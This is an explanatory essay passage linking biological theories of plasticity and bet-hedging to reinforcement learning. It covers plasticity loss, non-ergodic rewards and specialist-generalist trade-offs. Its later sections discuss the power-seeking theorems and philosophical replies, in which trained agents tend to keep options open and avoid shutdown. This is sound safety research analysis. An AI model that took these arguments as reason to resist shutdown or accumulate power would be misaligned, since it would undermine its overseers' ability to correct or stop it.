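Randomised training mixes different settings. An agent that instead trains on one task for a long time and then moves to another may forget the first, because training on the second changes the weights that the first depended on. It may also gradually lose the ability to learn anything new.

Machine-learning researchers call the second problem loss of plasticity. "Plasticity" here means the ability to improve through further training, which is closer to what biologists call evolvability than to phenotypic plasticity. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures plasticity as the fraction of a network's initial error on a test problem that a fixed number of training steps removes. If training cuts the error from 2.0 to 0.5, plasticity is 0.75. If the same amount of training later cuts it only from 2.0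 to 1.5, plasticity has fallen to 0.25.

In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the loss of plasticity, the ability to learn, by turning two standard image collections into sequences of tasks. The loss occurred in many types of network and with many training methods. Keeping the weights small reduced it substantially, especially when combined with small random changes to the weights. They also introduced continual backpropagation, which resets a small fraction of the network's less-used units after each example and appeared to preserve plasticity indefinitely.

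Later researchers have found several possible causes. Some units stop responding to any input, and the training algorithm can carry over settings that suited earlier tasks. In reinforcement learning, the data also change as the agent's behaviour changes. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) attributes the loss there partly to a weakening of the gradients, the signals the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights. A remedy aimed at this weakening improved learning across several algorithms, network designs and environments, including difficult tasks with simulated humanoid bodies.

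Most tests of plasticity loss change the task abruptly, for example by giving every image a new random label at once. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) made the transitions gradual. To change an image's label from "cat" to "dog", they reduced the weight on "cat" in small steps until all labels were equally likely, then increased the weight on "dog". In other tests, they blended old and new images or slowly replaced old examples with new ones.

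In four sets of image and text tasks, networks kept their ability to learn for longer when the changes were gradual. Liu and Mou argue that this is because the best weights also move gradually, so training can follow them, whereas an abrupt change can leave the network stuck near a poor solution. They prove this only for small changes and under simplifying assumptions about how error depends on the weights. If their explanation is right, standard tests overestimate how much of their ability to learn networks would lose in environments that change smoothly.

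Forgetting may be a larger problem than losing the ability to learn in some changing environments. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) tested agents on navigation and movement tasks in which conditions drifted continuously, without clear boundaries between tasks. It compared methods that preserve earlier learning with methods that restore the ability to learn, and the evidence pointed to instability, rather than too little plasticity, as the main cause of declining performance. Resetting part of the network might therefore help little when conditions drift. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), no single method is likely to work well in every environment, and researchers still need to establish which methods suit which kinds of change.

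## Does the biological logic apply to trained agents?

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the expected total reward per episode, where an episode is one complete run of a task. This is an arithmetic mean over episodes, so it corresponds to the straight contours in Levins' graph, even when the setting changes between episodes. Under the strong trade-off described earlier, with two equally common settings, such training favours a specialist with an average reward of 0.5 over a generalist with an average of 0.25. The specialist fails completely in half of its episodes, but those failures matter only because they lower its average.

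Training on averages can still produce broad competence, since under the weak trade-off the generalist scores 0.71 and the specialist 0.50. But agents trained this way lack the extra pressure towards breadth that organisms face when one bad year hits a whole generation.

### When losses compound

The average reward across many agents can differ from the average reward a single agent earns over a long run. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) calls rewards ergodic when the two averages agree and non-ergodic otherwise. Its example is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1 per cent chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe route 80, but a robot that always goes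 direct completes only 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed.

The length of an episode determines whether ordinary training would teach this robot caution. If an episode is a single trip, the direct route has the higher average. If an episode covers 23 or more trips and ends early when the robot is destroyed, the safe route has the higher expected total. Maximising an average can therefore discourage behaviour that risks a rare disaster, as long as episodes are long enough to include all the resulting losses.

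Longer episodes do not help when gains and losses multiply. Suppose an agent starts with 100 points and chooses what fraction of its total to stake on each toss of a fair coin. Heads adds 50 per cent of the stake and tails removes 40 per cent. An agent that stakes everything gains 5 per cent per toss on average, but one head and one tail multiply its total by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 tosses its expected total is about 13,000 points, while a run with 50 heads and 50 tails ends with about half a point.

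*Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) calculates that staking a quarter of the total gives the fastest long-run growth. With that stake, the same run of 50 heads and 50 tails ends with about 186 points. The same logic applies in Cohen's seed model, where a plant gives up some growth in good years so that a bad year does not wipe out its descendants.

Training does not find this solution by default. Baumann and colleagues describe an agent trained on the coin game with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent still lost points with the stakes it learned, though more slowly than if it had staked everything. Maximising the average reward per step over an endless run would not solve the problem either, because that objective also averages over many possible runs.

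Researchers have tried three remedies. The first rewards the agent for increases in a transformation of its total, such as the logarithm, instead of increases in the total itself. The second, from *Beyond expected value* (2025), combines the usual expected reward with an estimate of the growth rate along a single run, based on the geometric mean of recent results. The third makes the agent face the same choice many times within one training episode. All three improved results in the coin game. According to Baumann and colleagues, however, researchers have applied them only in relatively simple environments, such as a simulated lunar lander.

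When an agent earns a separate reward for each success, its gains do not compound, and pressure to avoid rare failures has to come from elsewhere. Designers can add a penalty for risk, and selection among whole systems can have the same effect. Suppose a developer tests several versions of an agent every month and discards any that fail badly. A version's monthly chances of survival multiply, as yearly chances do for a lineage of annual plants. A version with a 10 per cent chance of a bad failure each month therefore has only a 28 per cent chance of lasting a year (0.9¹²), however high its average score.

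Training a network to predict, the first stage of building a language model, follows a different rule from training it on average reward. Ku and colleagues scored each network in their character task by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. If 60 per cent of cases have the label 1 and the network cannot tell which ones, it does best by giving 1 a probability of 60 per cent. A bet-hedger likewise does best by producing each specialist as often as its environment occurs. A network that gives the correct answer a probability of zero incurs an unlimited penalty, so training on prediction penalises a network much more heavily for completely neglecting a rare setting than training on average reward does.

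### Counterparts in training

The training objective determines how results from different settings combine. The other conditions that matter in biology also have rough counterparts in training, though researchers have tested some much more than others.

| Biological condition | Counterpart in training | Predicted result | Evidence from trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of cues | How well observations or the prompt reveal the current setting | Reliable cues favour adjustment, and poor cues favour fixed behaviour | Yes, in small networks: Ku and colleagues; Lange and Sprekeler |
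| Speed of change | How long a setting lasts, compared with an episode and with the whole of training | Agents adjust if a setting lasts long enough to learn about but not throughout training | Partial: the same two studies each tested part of this |
| Strength of the trade-off | How much improvement in one setting worsens the same network's results in another | A weak trade-off favours one broad policy, and a strong one favours a specialist unless cues let the agent switch | No direct test in the experiments described above |
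| Cost of flexibility | How hard it is to learn to adjust, plus any exploration or computation this takes | A high cost favours fixed behaviour | Partial: Ku and colleagues varied how hard the fixed solution was to learn |

The missing evidence on trade-offs matters most for the question of whether agents become generalists. To get it, researchers would need to compare generalist networks with specialist networks of the same size, much as the yeast and mite experiments compared generalists with specialists.

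Slow environmental change also affects trained agents differently from organisms. A population of organisms can keep adapting to it genetically, but an agent whose weights stay fixed after release has to rely on breadth or on adjusting within its own lifetime.

Biologists have mostly looked for a disadvantage to maintaining plasticity, but for networks the difficulty of learning each strategy also matters. Ku and colleagues estimated this difficulty by adding up a network's errors over training in conditions that strongly favoured one strategy. By this measure, storing the answers in the weights was easier in the wave task, and using the prompt was easier in the character task. In both tasks, networks began with the easier strategy.

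When the character labels never changed, networks that had started by using the prompt gradually came to rely on their weights, except where the prompt was always correct. Ku and colleagues compare this with genetic assimilation, in which a response to a cue becomes fixed. Conrad Waddington exposed fruit fly pupae to heat, which caused some to develop wings without a cross-vein. After he repeatedly bred from the affected flies, their descendants developed such wings without the heat. An agent's flexibility can therefore depend on when its training stops as well as on its training environment. The networks had only four layers, and Ku and colleagues claim that training and evolution are similar in function, not in mechanism.

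### Breadth and keeping options open

Even if changing settings produce broadly competent agents, those agents need not keep their options open. Broad competence and adjustment to cues are both ways of doing well in different settings. Preserving options means avoiding steps that would rule out later courses of action, and gaining power means becoming able to bring about more than before, for example by acquiring resources.

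Many organisms do well in a range of conditions without keeping options open for later. The mites that lived on both wheat and barley, for example, did well on both plants. Flexible organisms often commit themselves too, as male dung beetles do when they grow horns, and irreversible development was favoured in much of Botero and colleagues' model. A dormant seed comes closer to keeping an option open, since it can still germinate in a later year, but it gains no resources while it waits.

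A small example shows when waiting is worthwhile. An agent has to prepare for one of two environments, and it earns 1 if it prepares for the right one and 0 otherwise. The first environment occurs with probability p. If the agent commits now, it should choose the likelier environment, and its expected payoff is

max(p, 1 − p).

If it waits for a cue that is correct with probability q, and waiting costs c, its expected payoff from following the cue is

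q − c.

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.9, committing yields an expected reward of 0.6. Waiting yields 0.7 if it carries a penalty of 0.2, but only 0.5 if the penalty is 0.4. The agent should therefore wait only if the penalty is less than 0.3. If the first environment occurred 90 per cent of the time, following the same cue would do no better than committing to that environment, so any penalty for waiting would make it better to commit.

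In reinforcement learning, part of the penalty for waiting comes from the discount factor, a number below 1 by which training multiplies a reward for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.95 and no other penalty, the cue in the example is worth waiting for only if it arrives within seven steps. Designers choose the discount factor, so they partly decide how long the agent will wait.

Breadth can also reduce the value of waiting. Suppose the agent could instead prepare in a way that earns 0.75 in either environment. This is better than either committing to one environment or waiting, which lowers the payoff by 0.2. An agent that can cope with whatever happens has less reason to delay a decision, so training that produces breadth could make agents less inclined to keep their options open.

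### The theorems on power-seeking

The main formal argument that agents will keep options open does not depend on the environment changing. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) consider an environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. They ask which actions are best under most reward functions, which are ways of assigning rewards to the states.

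In one of their examples, a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, the player can go left and die, or go right and finish with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose a reward function assigns 10, 5 and 0 points to these three outcomes in some order. Survival is the better choice under four of the six possible reward functions, because it can lead to two of the three outcomes.

Turner and colleagues define a state's power as, roughly, the best reward an agent can achieve from there, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state averages 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in averages 2/3, and one with nine states to choose from averages 9/10. Turner and colleagues prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best policy under most reward functions keeps options open and avoids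 shutdown.

Their theorems apply only to optimal policies, which trained agents rarely learn. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replace optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its settings, such as the reward function, can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one.

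Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the idea with the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player can collect a key in the first room but has to leave to find a sword. An agent that values the key more than the sword may stay in the room. If its designers swap the two values, a competent training algorithm will produce an agent that leaves. Swapping the values won't have this effect if the algorithm explores too poorly to leave the room. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect the tendency to become stronger as algorithms improve.

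Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that an agent learns a goal chosen at random from all those consistent with its behaviour in training. The agent then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or continue. It can enter the shutdown state only once, but if it continues, it can visit some other states repeatedly and collect their rewards each time. If n such states are within reach and the agent gives enough weight to later rewards, at least n goals favour continuing for every goal that favours shutdown. With nine such states, at least 90 per cent of the goals that favour one choice over the other favour continuing.

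This result also assumes, among other things, that no reward is negative and that the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state it visited in training. The assumption of a random goal is strong, because designers try to reward what they want and training may favour some of the compatible goals over others.

The biological models of Levins and his successors always measure success by reproduction and vary the environment, whereas the power-seeking theorems keep the environment's rules fixed and vary the goal. A regular cycle of seasons can still fit into such a model if each state includes the season, but Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness can break the symmetries their main theorem needs. The theorems therefore give no reason to expect agents trained in changing settings to keep more options open than agents trained in stable ones.

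### What philosophers dispute

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help with many aims, but Gallow does not try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Likewise, an agent that wants only to deliver milk as soon as possible would lose time by stopping to gather resources.

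Gallow then considers an agent whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. In a one-off choice between any two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either. In a sequence of decisions, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later. Gallow argues that this is not a bias towards survival, resources or power, although the two may overlap in particular decisions. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the related objection that agents have several goals and may not be willing to pursue one at the expense of all the others, so the usefulness of power does not show that they will seek it.

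*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original claim. It defines power as the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. If one situation allows everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If that situation also extends the agent's control in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it and will even accept some risk to get there. Information fits this pattern too when the agent gives up nothing to get it, because the agent can ignore what it learns. In the commit-or-wait example, waiting is never worse than committing if the delay itself does no harm.

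Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices in a way that predicts what agents with unknown goals will do. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

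| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with all but one outcome | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Satisfied with only one outcome | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The figures are the agent's chances of a satisfactory outcome. The two agents want different kinds of control, so an observer who does not know their goals cannot rank the situations by power in a way that predicts their choices. This difficulty largely disappears if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome. Tarsney thinks the argument may predict relatively little where many agents hold power and seeking it is risky.

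Gallow and Tarsney both find that agents have some tendency to keep choices available, but neither thinks this alone shows that advanced AI would be catastrophic. Their results concern agents with unknown goals, whereas biologists usually know what selection favours and can calculate whether keeping an option has a net benefit.

### How far the analogy goes

The best argument for applying the biological theory to trained agents is that much of its mathematics does not depend on biology. Levins' method needs only a set of achievable types, their results in each setting and a rule for combining those results. Training that keeps whatever scores well has all three. The theory has also made successful predictions about Lange and Sprekeler's networks and Ku and colleagues' transformers, even though transformers are very different from living organisms.

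The strongest argument against applying the biological logic to trained agents is that they may have foresight. Natural selection cannot preserve a trait because it will be useful later, but an agent that plans can work out that an irreversible step would be a mistake, even if it never met that situation in training. If we rely on evidence from organisms, we could therefore underestimate how often capable agents will keep their options open.

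A network also uses many of the same weights in every setting, so learning one task can help with another or interfere with it. Help would weaken the trade-off between tasks, and interference would strengthen it. Designers can often reduce interference by making the network larger, whereas a bird with both a large gut and a large brain would need more energy to maintain them. A network may also be able to store several specialised behaviours and use a cue to select one. If so, the choice between a generalist and a specialist matters less than it does for an organism with a single fixed phenotype.

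Some biological results, such as the advantage of specialist mutations in fluctuating environments, depend on competition between lineages. Ordinary training lacks this competition because it adjusts one network at a time. The specialist advantage could still appear in simulated evolution, where many variants compete.

Designers also choose which settings an agent trains in and how often, and this choice has no equivalent in nature. Suppose a rare setting makes up 20 per cent of an agent's eventual use. Under the weak trade-off, training for the best average score in those proportions gives 0.24 in the rare setting and 0.97 in the common one. If designers make the rare setting half of training instead, the best policy scores 0.71 in both, so they get a generalist without any compounding losses.

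Designers can also use their control over training to discourage agents from seeking power. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith considers the objection that humans seek power because of how they evolved, and that AI systems will not share that history. He replies that the main argument rests on power being useful, not on a comparison with humans. He takes more seriously a stronger version of the objection, which is that human evolution was not directed at preventing power-seeking, so training AI systems not to seek power in unintended ways may be easier than human history suggests. That training would have to work across a wide range of situations, including ones the designers did not foresee. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem applies to such a case, where training has not settled what the agent will do.
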